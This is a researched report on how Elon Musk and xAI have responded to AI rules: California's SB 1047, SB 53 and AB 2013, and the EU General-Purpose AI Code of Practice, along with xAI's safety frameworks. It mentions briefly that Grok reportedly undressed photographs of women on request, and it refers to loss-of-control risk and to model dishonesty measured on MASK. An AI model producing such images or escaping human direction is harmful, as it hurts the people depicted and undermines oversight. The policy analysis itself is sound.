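# Elon Musk and xAI on AI regulation: SB 1047, the EU Code of Practice and California's transparency laws

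## Musk, xAI and the kinds of rule at issue

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and controls xAI, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. He has called for governments to oversee AI since at least 2014, but his and xAI's responses to specific rules have varied. Musk endorsed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in August 2024. xAI signed one of the three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. In December 2025, it sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to describe their training data. Whether these positions are consistent depends on what each measure requires and whether Musk or xAI was speaking.

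### xAI and its names

Musk co-founded OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2015. He then fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had sued the company twice by August 2024 (Hetzner, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, 2024). He founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. xAI absorbed the social network X in March 2025, according to Glitchwire, a small technology site. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, 2026). Three months later, Musk announced in a post that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and would continue as SpaceXAI (Bernama, *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company*, 2026). xAI formally changed its name five months after the purchase, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*.

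A lawsuit that began under the name xAI now appears in press reports under the name SpaceXAI. Both names refer to the same business, and xAI is still the more familiar.

### Frontier models, training data and three kinds of duty

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the most capable model of one year is ordinary the next, lawmakers use a measurable proxy, usually the computing power used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 1047 started from the same figure and added a training cost of more than $100 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Thresholds this high cover xAI and a handful of rivals but exclude most start-ups. AB 2013 has no such threshold and applies to developers of any size whose generative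 AI is offered to Californians.

Training data is the text, images, computer code, audio and video from which a model learns. Developers scrape much of it from the web, license some and generate some with other models. xAI can also draw on posts from X. Companies have reason to keep their choice and mixture of data secret, because it affects how good a model is. But much of the material belongs to someone else, so authors and publishers have reason to want companies to disclose what they used.

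The rules at issue impose three kinds of duty. Safety duties require a developer to assess and reduce the risk that its model causes severe harm. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut down a runaway model. Disclosure duties require a developer to publish specified information, such as the high-level summary of training data required by AB 2013. Copyright duties govern how a developer obtains and uses protected works. Signatories to the EU Code's copyright chapter, for example, agree to respect the machine-readable signals that website owners use to refuse scraping.

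These categories overlap in practice. SB 53, which California passed in 2025 after SB 1047 failed, regulates safety through disclosure by requiring frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets contain copyrighted material but does not forbid its use. The distinction still matters for judging whether a company is consistent, because each kind of duty burdens it differently. Safety testing takes staff and may delay a release. Disclosure gives information to competitors and potential plaintiffs, and copyright rules can stop a company from using the data. A company could therefore accept safety testing but oppose disclosure and copyright rules without contradicting itself.

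A binding law applies to everyone within its scope, and the state can penalise those who break it. A company that objects can ask a court to strike the law down. A voluntary code binds only those who sign it. The EU Code is voluntary, but it exists to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that refuses to sign a chapter must still meet the Act's requirements on that subject and show compliance in another way. A bill that never becomes law, like SB 1047, binds nobody, so endorsing it commits the endorser to very little.

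### Musk on regulation, 2014 to 2024

At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium in October 2014, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI, at the national and perhaps the international level. He was firmer in July 2017, when he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulators should act before harm occurred, because by the time they reacted it would be too late.

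In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The Washington Times (2024) counted more than 1,000 technology leaders among the signatories and noted that Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 20%. Musk founded xAI in 2023.

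The referee comparison also dates from 2023. After a closed meeting between technology executives and US senators that September, Musk said that AI needed a referee, as sports do. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, he said an independent third party should be able to observe what the leading companies were doing and sound the alarm if it had concerns. This is a fairly modest role, since nothing in his description gives the referee the power to halt a release or fine a developer. SB 1047 went further, since it would have made companies liable for certain harms.

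Musk made his broadest claim about his own record in his post of 26 August 2024 supporting SB 1047: "For over 20 years, I have been an advocate for AI regulation." He explained, in Hetzner's transcription, that society regulates any product or technology that poses a potential risk. His best-known public calls for oversight began in 2014, about ten years before the post. He may have argued for regulation in private much earlier, but the public record shows long-standing advocacy that doesn't quite match his claim. His comparison with ordinary products is more informative than the number. Makers of cars and medicines have to satisfy safety rules before they sell anything, which matches what he told the governors in 2017.

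### The statements of 2025 and 2026

Much of the American argument in these two years was about which level of government should write the rules. In November 2025 President Trump called for a single federal standard in place of state laws, as Axios reported in *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). An executive order followed a month later, and in June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft Great American AI Act that would create a nationwide framework, according to WLF (2026), a legal commentary blog. Musk does not appear to have taken a side in his own words, but by April 2026 his companies had challenged AI laws in California, Minnesota and Colorado in federal court, with what Miller (2026), in *Musk's legal fight against US state AI laws grows*, called "mixed success". These lawsuits do not show whether the companies would prefer a federal law or no law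 at all.

Musk has been clearer about who should check frontier models. In an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026, he proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that each give its rivals a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem that the developer was not working to fix. He said officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model should be released, whereas "competitors can keep each other honest". Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others already exchange threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, but that its members do not show each other unreleased models and xAI is not a member.

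This is a real change from 2023, when the referee was independent of the companies. The reviewers of 2026 are competing companies. They have the expertise that Musk thinks officials lack, but unlike an outsider, they also have reasons to delay a competitor's launch or to go easy on one another.

On 1 September 2026 Musk spoke to a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where the US government was pressing other countries to avoid new AI rules. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) quotes him as saying that EU policy "inhibits progress". According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), he argued that new technologies should be legal by default and that heavy regulation protects large firms, which have access to government leaders, at the expense of start-ups. He compared start-ups to saplings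 among grown trees. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"*, described the same position as allowing new technology in principle and regulating once problems appear.

That is close to the opposite of what Musk told the governors in 2017, when he warned against waiting for problems. The occasion may explain some of the difference. Here he was talking about new technology in general and Europe in particular, and someone can believe that most inventions should be legal by default but make an exception for AI. But the meeting was about AI regulation, and the reports do not show him making that exception.

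Eleven days later he seemed to lean the other way. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading laboratories with the same access as employees. Altman agreed and promised to admit such evaluators to OpenAI. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Bates (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, presented this as backing for a slowdown, which is a fair but limited reading. Musk did not say whether he accepted the evaluators, the slower pace or only the diagnosis, and unlike Altman he promised nothing on his company's behalf. Two days later President Trump dismissed the calls for new guardrails, as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. By 17 September neither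 Musk nor Altman had publicly defended the idea against Trump, according to the commentator Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*.

In October the biographer Walter Isaacson asked Musk how he came to be training large models after calling for a pause. According to the translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk answered that the threat to human survival remains, but that no individual can stop a worldwide race. He could only watch or take part, he said, and taking part might let him influence its direction. He had given much the same justification when he started xAI.

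In his later statements, Musk rates the danger of AI about as high as he did before. He still thinks it could be catastrophic, and when someone else proposes slowing down, he still says that would be right. But he has moved away from the view that government should act first, so his 2024 endorsement probably doesn't reflect his current view of state regulation.

### Why a post and a filing are different evidence

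A post by Musk is a personal statement that does not oblige xAI to do anything. He can write it in a minute, hedge it (California "should probably" pass SB 1047) and drop the subject the next day. It is decent evidence of what he thought, or wanted people to believe he thought, when he wrote it.

A court filing is a corporate act. Lawyers draft it to win a particular case for a client, so they choose arguments that a judge might accept, and they may plead several when any one would be enough. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI's challenge to AB 2013 rests on free speech, property in trade secrets and vagueness. It would be a mistake to read all three as Musk's political philosophy. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that one could plausibly infer that the company wants no government disclosure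 requirements for AI at all, but cautioned, "It’s a very doctrinal brief because it’s a very doctrinal argument." A filing does show that the company will spend money and risk its reputation to be rid of a duty, which a post rarely shows. Signing a chapter of the EU Code is also a corporate act, and a more deliberate one than a post, because it creates expectations that regulators can hold the company to.

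The two kinds of evidence are not independent, since Musk controls xAI and could presumably stop a lawsuit he disliked. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the case relies heavily on what the companies' four leaders said in public on 12 September. The suit therefore treats Musk's reply to Amodei as something xAI did. Musk's July proposal would invite the same complaint, because it would have rivals inspect one another's unreleased models.

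| Measure | Kind of duty | Response of Musk or xAI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California bill, 2024) | Safety | Musk endorsed it on 26 August 2024 | Never became law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AB 2013 (California law, 2024) | Disclosure | xAI sued on 29 December 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026; xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit |
| The Code (EU, July 2025) | Safety, disclosure and copyright, in separate chapters | xAI signed the safety and security chapter only, in July 2025 | Voluntary; the AI Act's own duties apply to signatories and non-signatories alike |
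| SB 53 (California law, 2025) | Disclosure about safety | xAI's AB 2013 suit does not target it, though a broad ruling could weaken it | In force since 1 January 2026 |

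## Safety duties in California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Musk endorsed it six months later, two days before the state Assembly voted on it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 California enacted a much weaker successor, SB 53, on which Musk seems to have made no public comment.

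### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, while the cost thresholds would have risen only with inflation. The cost thresholds protected start-ups, because as chips improve a small company may be able to perform 10²⁶ operations for much less than $100 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, projected that around 30 notable models would pass 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027.

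The duties in SB 1047 concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. Most everyday complaints about chatbots, such as bias or offensive language, therefore fell outside the bill.

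Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and build a way to shut it down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol that described the tests for critical harm and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed the protocol.

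Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This ban is the clearest difference between SB 1047 and the later disclosure laws, which allow a company to release a model even if its published assessment is alarming.

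SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer to sign an annual compliance statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could have redacted trade secrets from the published protocol and audit report, but the attorney general could have demanded the full versions.

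The attorney general would have enforced these duties in civil court, with remedies including damages and court orders. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. They would have applied only if a violation, from 2026 onwards, caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

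Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI began in about September 2024, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the bill's threshold. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* puts the cost at around $490 million, nearly five times the bill's cost threshold. Both figures are rough, because Epoch AI based its calculations largely on public statements by xAI that it found "often vague", but they would have to be about five times too high for the bill not to cover Grok 4. If $490 million is close to the cloud price that the bill specified, the largest fine would have been about $49 million for a first violation and about $147 million for a later one. A bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, so the duties that applied before training would presumably have come too late for Grok 4, but those that applied before release would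 not have.

### Musk's post, the votes and the veto

On 26 August 2024, Musk posted that, "all things considered", he thought California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He called it "a tough call" that "will make some people upset". He also said he had long advocated regulation, and compared AI with "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public". Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quotes the post in full.

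The comparison fits SB 1047 only in part. Like the rules for cars, the bill would have kept dangerous products off the market. But AI developers would have written their own tests and defended them as reasonable, whereas carmakers must pass crash tests that a regulator designs. Musk did not discuss this or any other provision, so his post shows that he supported the bill as a whole, but not what he thought of specific parts such as the audits.

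Most of xAI's large rivals opposed SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) summarises their positions. OpenAI argued that outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Meta lobbied against the bill as overly broad, objecting to risk assessments before release and to licensing, although the final text contained no licensing scheme. Google DeepMind also opposed it. Anthropic first raised concerns and helped to shape the final version. Its chief executive then concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, a view about as hedged as Musk's. For xAI, the institute lists only Musk's post, and the company seems to have made no separate statement.

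The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Musk's post probably did not decide the outcome, given these margins.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The first objection implies that the bill covered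 too few models, while the second implies that it covered too many uses. Neither contradicts Musk's general claim that AI needs regulation.

### Why Musk may have endorsed SB 1047

Long-held conviction is the best-supported explanation for Musk's backing of SB 1047. The bill was meant to prevent harm before it occurred, as he had urged regulators to do in 2017. He also expected his post backing the bill to annoy people. Hetzner reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it. Musk's later response to SB 53 weakens this explanation, because if he firmly believed in state safety laws, he might have been expected to back that bill too, or at least to complain that it was too weak.

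The idea that Musk supported the bill to hurt his rivals remains conjecture. He had a motive, since he was suing OpenAI, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. But a law that applies equally to every frontier developer helps xAI only if it slows the others down more, and the evidence suggests that it would not. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass 10²⁶ operations was xAI's own Grok-3, in February 2025. Hetzner notes that xAI had just opened a large new computing cluster in Memphis when Musk wrote the post, so he could hardly have been surprised. He may have thought that xAI could comply more easily than its rivals, or that as a newcomer it had less to lose from a general slowdown, but nothing he said or filed supports either idea.

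Endorsing SB 1047 placed little burden on xAI, because none of its models had yet crossed the bill's threshold and the governor could still veto it. Complying would have been harder, since the duties would have applied to xAI within months. The company's record with voluntary commitments suggests that it would have struggled. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reports, based on findings by the watchdog group The Midas Project, that xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 but missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version. SB 1047 would have required a finished protocol before training started. The small burden of endorsement may therefore explain why Musk felt free to post his support, but it does not explain well why he would want the bill to become law.

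### SB 53: safety through publication

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

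SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, addresses catastrophic risk, as SB 1047 did, but omits most of that bill's requirements.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million |
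| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Shutdown capability | Mandatory before training | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
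| Largest fine | 10% of the training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer handles ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million, but legislators cut both to meet opponents' concerns.

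Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that a law about catastrophic risk should require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This slightly understates SB 53, because a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, which gives its promises some legal force. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can make its promises much harder to break by keeping them vague.

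SB 53 also lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 had also allowed redactions for trade secrets, but it gave the attorney general the unredacted protocol on request, a clause that SB 53 dropped. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected, arguing that SB 53 should exempt trade secrets from disclosure instead of making developers justify redacting them. xAI soon made a related complaint about AB 2013.

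Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a public position on SB 53 before it became law. The Future of Life Institute, which had credited Musk's 2024 post endorsing SB 1047 to xAI, recorded "No public stance" on SB 53 for the company in November 2025. It found no public stance from OpenAI or Meta either. The Assembly committee's September 2025 list of supporters and opponents includes Anthropic, in support, but neither xAI nor Musk. It is therefore unclear from the public record what Musk thought of the law.

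### xAI's safety framework

xAI (2025) wrote its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework to comply with SB 53. The framework is dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect and one day after xAI sued over AB 2013, another California disclosure law. xAI also attached a short AB 2013 statement to the framework.

Much of the framework was not new, and its description of its scope closely follows xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which the company published in August, before SB 53 passed. Both documents cover malicious use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. The December version adds the statutory definition of catastrophic risk and a statement that the framework "complies with" SB 53, but it does not go through the law's ten subjects one by one to show how.

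The framework sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. xAI built a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The model must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie.

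The MASK limit is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The limit on restricted questions is much tighter, but it measures how well the safeguards hold, not what the model could do without them. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they define thresholds for *capabilities* that could pose a catastrophic risk. xAI names several tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, but attaches no threshold to any of them. It wrote that it planned to add more. A critic could fairly call this a gap, though xAI could answer that the law only requires a description of its approach, however thin. Outsiders can run MASK themselves, but the biology and chemistry questions are internal, so for those they have to rely on xAI's reported result.

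xAI's practical commitments vary in strength. It worked with SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and others to identify critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons, and it uses filters to block detailed help with those steps. It relied mainly on training its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, because outside assessors had found the models less capable than a human professional. It also promised to protect employees who report concerns. Its commitment on emergencies is weaker, as xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. SB 1047, which Musk endorsed, would have required the company to build a shutdown capability before training and to spell out in detail when it would use it.

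Some of the best-known complaints about xAI's conduct fall outside the framework's main concerns. Wiggers mentioned a report that Grok would undress photographs of women when users asked, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, raised the same problem alongside the missed deadline. Such conduct is evidence of how carefully xAI releases products, but not of a breach of SB 53, which focuses on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses.

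xAI (2026) replaced the framework on 30 June 2026 with a version built around the safety chapter of the EU Code. It covers more ground, adding harmful manipulation as a risk and state-sponsored hackers as a threat to plan for. It is also franker about cyberattacks: xAI now accepts that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help. And it commits xAI to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is firmer than anything in the December text. But both numerical limits have gone, along with the names of the benchmarks, so a reader can no longer tell what "acceptable" means.

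Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Dropping the only two numerical conditions for release looks like a material change, yet the June document gives no reasons and does not mention California's law. xAI may have published its reasons separately. If it did not, it has probably failed to meet one of the few duties in SB 53 that an outsider can check.

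## The EU Code of Practice: why xAI signed one chapter of three

xAI is the only company on the European Commission's list of signatories to have split the Code, accepting the safety and security chapter but not those on transparency and copyright. Since the AI Act binds xAI on all three subjects anyway, the choice mainly affects how the company must prove that it complies.

### The Act's duties and the Code's chapters

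The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 53 applies to every provider, roughly any company that puts such a model on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. CSET counts Grok 3 as a model with systemic risk.

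The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the Code supplies it. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter to Article 55. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* notes that the Code does not cover one Article 53 duty, the public summary of training content. xAI would have had to publish that summary whichever chapters it signed.

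The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office, which supervises these companies, will focus on checking that signatories follow the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter can't rely on the Code to show compliance on that chapter's subject. It must report its own measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, and it can expect more requests for information. CSET calls the signatories' advantage a "presumption of conformity", which is slightly too strong, since the Act reserves that presumption for formal technical standards. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

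### What the safety and security chapter asks

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, first requires a company to write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model in the EU, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each update, it must record what changed and why in a changelog. xAI gave no reasons in its public framework of June 2026 for dropping its numerical limits, though the AI Office may have received a fuller version.

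The company then identifies the risks its model poses. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk might arise.

For each risk, the company runs state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and studies of how much it helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The company also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and it continues monitoring after release. Unless the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, the company must give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who publish what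 they find if they follow certain rules.

The company compares the results with acceptance criteria it set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, such as filters or restricted access, and assess the model again. This is closer to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases than to anything in SB 53, except that under the Code the company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

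Under a separate security commitment, the company names the attackers it intends to keep out, including its own insiders, and protects the model from theft until it deletes the model or releases it for download. Before release, it sends the AI Office a model report that justifies releasing the model and states what would undermine that justification. The report must also describe the model's architecture, training method and data. The company must track and report serious incidents.

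CSET judged these measures "significantly more rigorous and comprehensive" than the best current practice. It also found two weaknesses: companies choose their own risk limits, and they have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only in narrow circumstances.

### xAI's statement and the other companies

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, two days before the Act's duties began. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company's post on X. xAI wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign that chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach". The post does not identify a single measure that xAI objected to. Nor did the company answer when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters.

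By September 2026, the European Commission had listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and much smaller firms. The Commission lists xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. Meta and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Meta had argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

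Google shared some of xAI's complaints but signed anyway. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google objected to requirements that went beyond existing EU copyright law and to demands that might expose trade secrets. Evidently a company could think the copyright chapter excessive and still prefer the easier supervision that came with signing it.

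### An example: the copyright policy

EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting these opt-outs.

Google signed the full Code, so it can follow the Code's copyright measures. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) requires it to set out its copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) describes the commitments on web crawling, which cover piracy sites, opt-outs and technical barriers such as paywalls. If the AI Office questions Google's policy, Google can produce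 the document and show that it follows the policy. Google would still have to check the policy against each member state's copyright law, and rights holders could still sue.

xAI has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are good enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with the Code's. An outsider can attempt a rough one from the training-data summary that xAI updated in August 2026, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

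| Subject | Full signatory's commitment | xAI's summary | What xAI would still need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and other suitable signals | xAI "respects instructions" not to train on crawled content, and excludes X users who opt out | Which signals its crawler recognises |
| Piracy sites | Exclude sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe persistently on a commercial scale | xAI uses a US government list of piracy markets "as a signal" | How it treats sites that only European authorities have identified |
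| Paywalls | Respect effective technical barriers | No information | That its crawler does not bypass them |
| Policy document | Keep one document and name who is responsible | No information | That such a policy exists and that someone enforces it |

xAI may have given the AI Office better answers in private. Its public answers have already improved. The first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, mentioned only "opt-out signals" and the X users. The August version added the sentences on web data and piracy sites ten days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. That timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered, although xAI did not explain the change.

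### How well xAI's objections hold up

xAI has some independent support on copyright. In March 2025 Bruegel (2025), a Brussels economics think tank, called the third draft of the Code "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". But Bruegel was criticising a draft, and it endorsed two of the draft's main ideas: that companies should train only on lawfully accessible content and that models should not reproduce protected works for users.

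The drafters answered that they were explaining an existing duty. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the measures specify what it means to "put in place" a copyright policy. This argument is persuasive on opt-outs, because rights holders already had a legal right to refuse text and data mining, and making crawlers obey robots.txt is about the least a company could do to respect that right.

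It is less persuasive about training outside Europe. The copyright chapter covers every model a signatory places on the EU market, so a signatory that trains in the United States must apply a policy based on European law to work it does under American law. xAI may have had this in mind when it wrote "over-reach", though it never said so. Refusing to sign the chapter would not have solved the problem, because the Act's preamble applies the copyright duty wherever training takes place.

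The EU's Court of Justice may clarify part of this. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* identifies the case as the court's first on generative AI and copyright. Szpunar treated training as copying, but thought the text-and-data-mining exception could cover it without unreasonably prejudicing rights holders. If the court agrees, opt-outs will become the main limit on training, and the Code's measures on them will look like ordinary application of the law. Szpunar also discussed training outside the EU, but he considered the questions about training hypothetical in this case, so the court may not answer them.

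Rights holders think the rules require too little disclosure. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that 38 organisations of creators and rights holders complained that the Act's implementing measures did not give them enough information to exercise their rights. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* argues that the Commission watered down the template for training-data summaries by accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. xAI's summary, for example, puts Grok 4.5 in the top band for text, above 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Maynard found that an open model with only three billion parameters is in the same band.

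The claim about innovation is harder to test, because xAI offered no estimate of the harm. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and suited to their needs, which promotes the Code more than it answers the objection. The number of small companies that signed all three chapters is better evidence that the burden is bearable, but Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe. The objection may therefore have some merit as a criticism of the Act, but it is a weak reason to refuse two chapters of a voluntary code when the underlying duties apply anyway.

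### Principle or convenience

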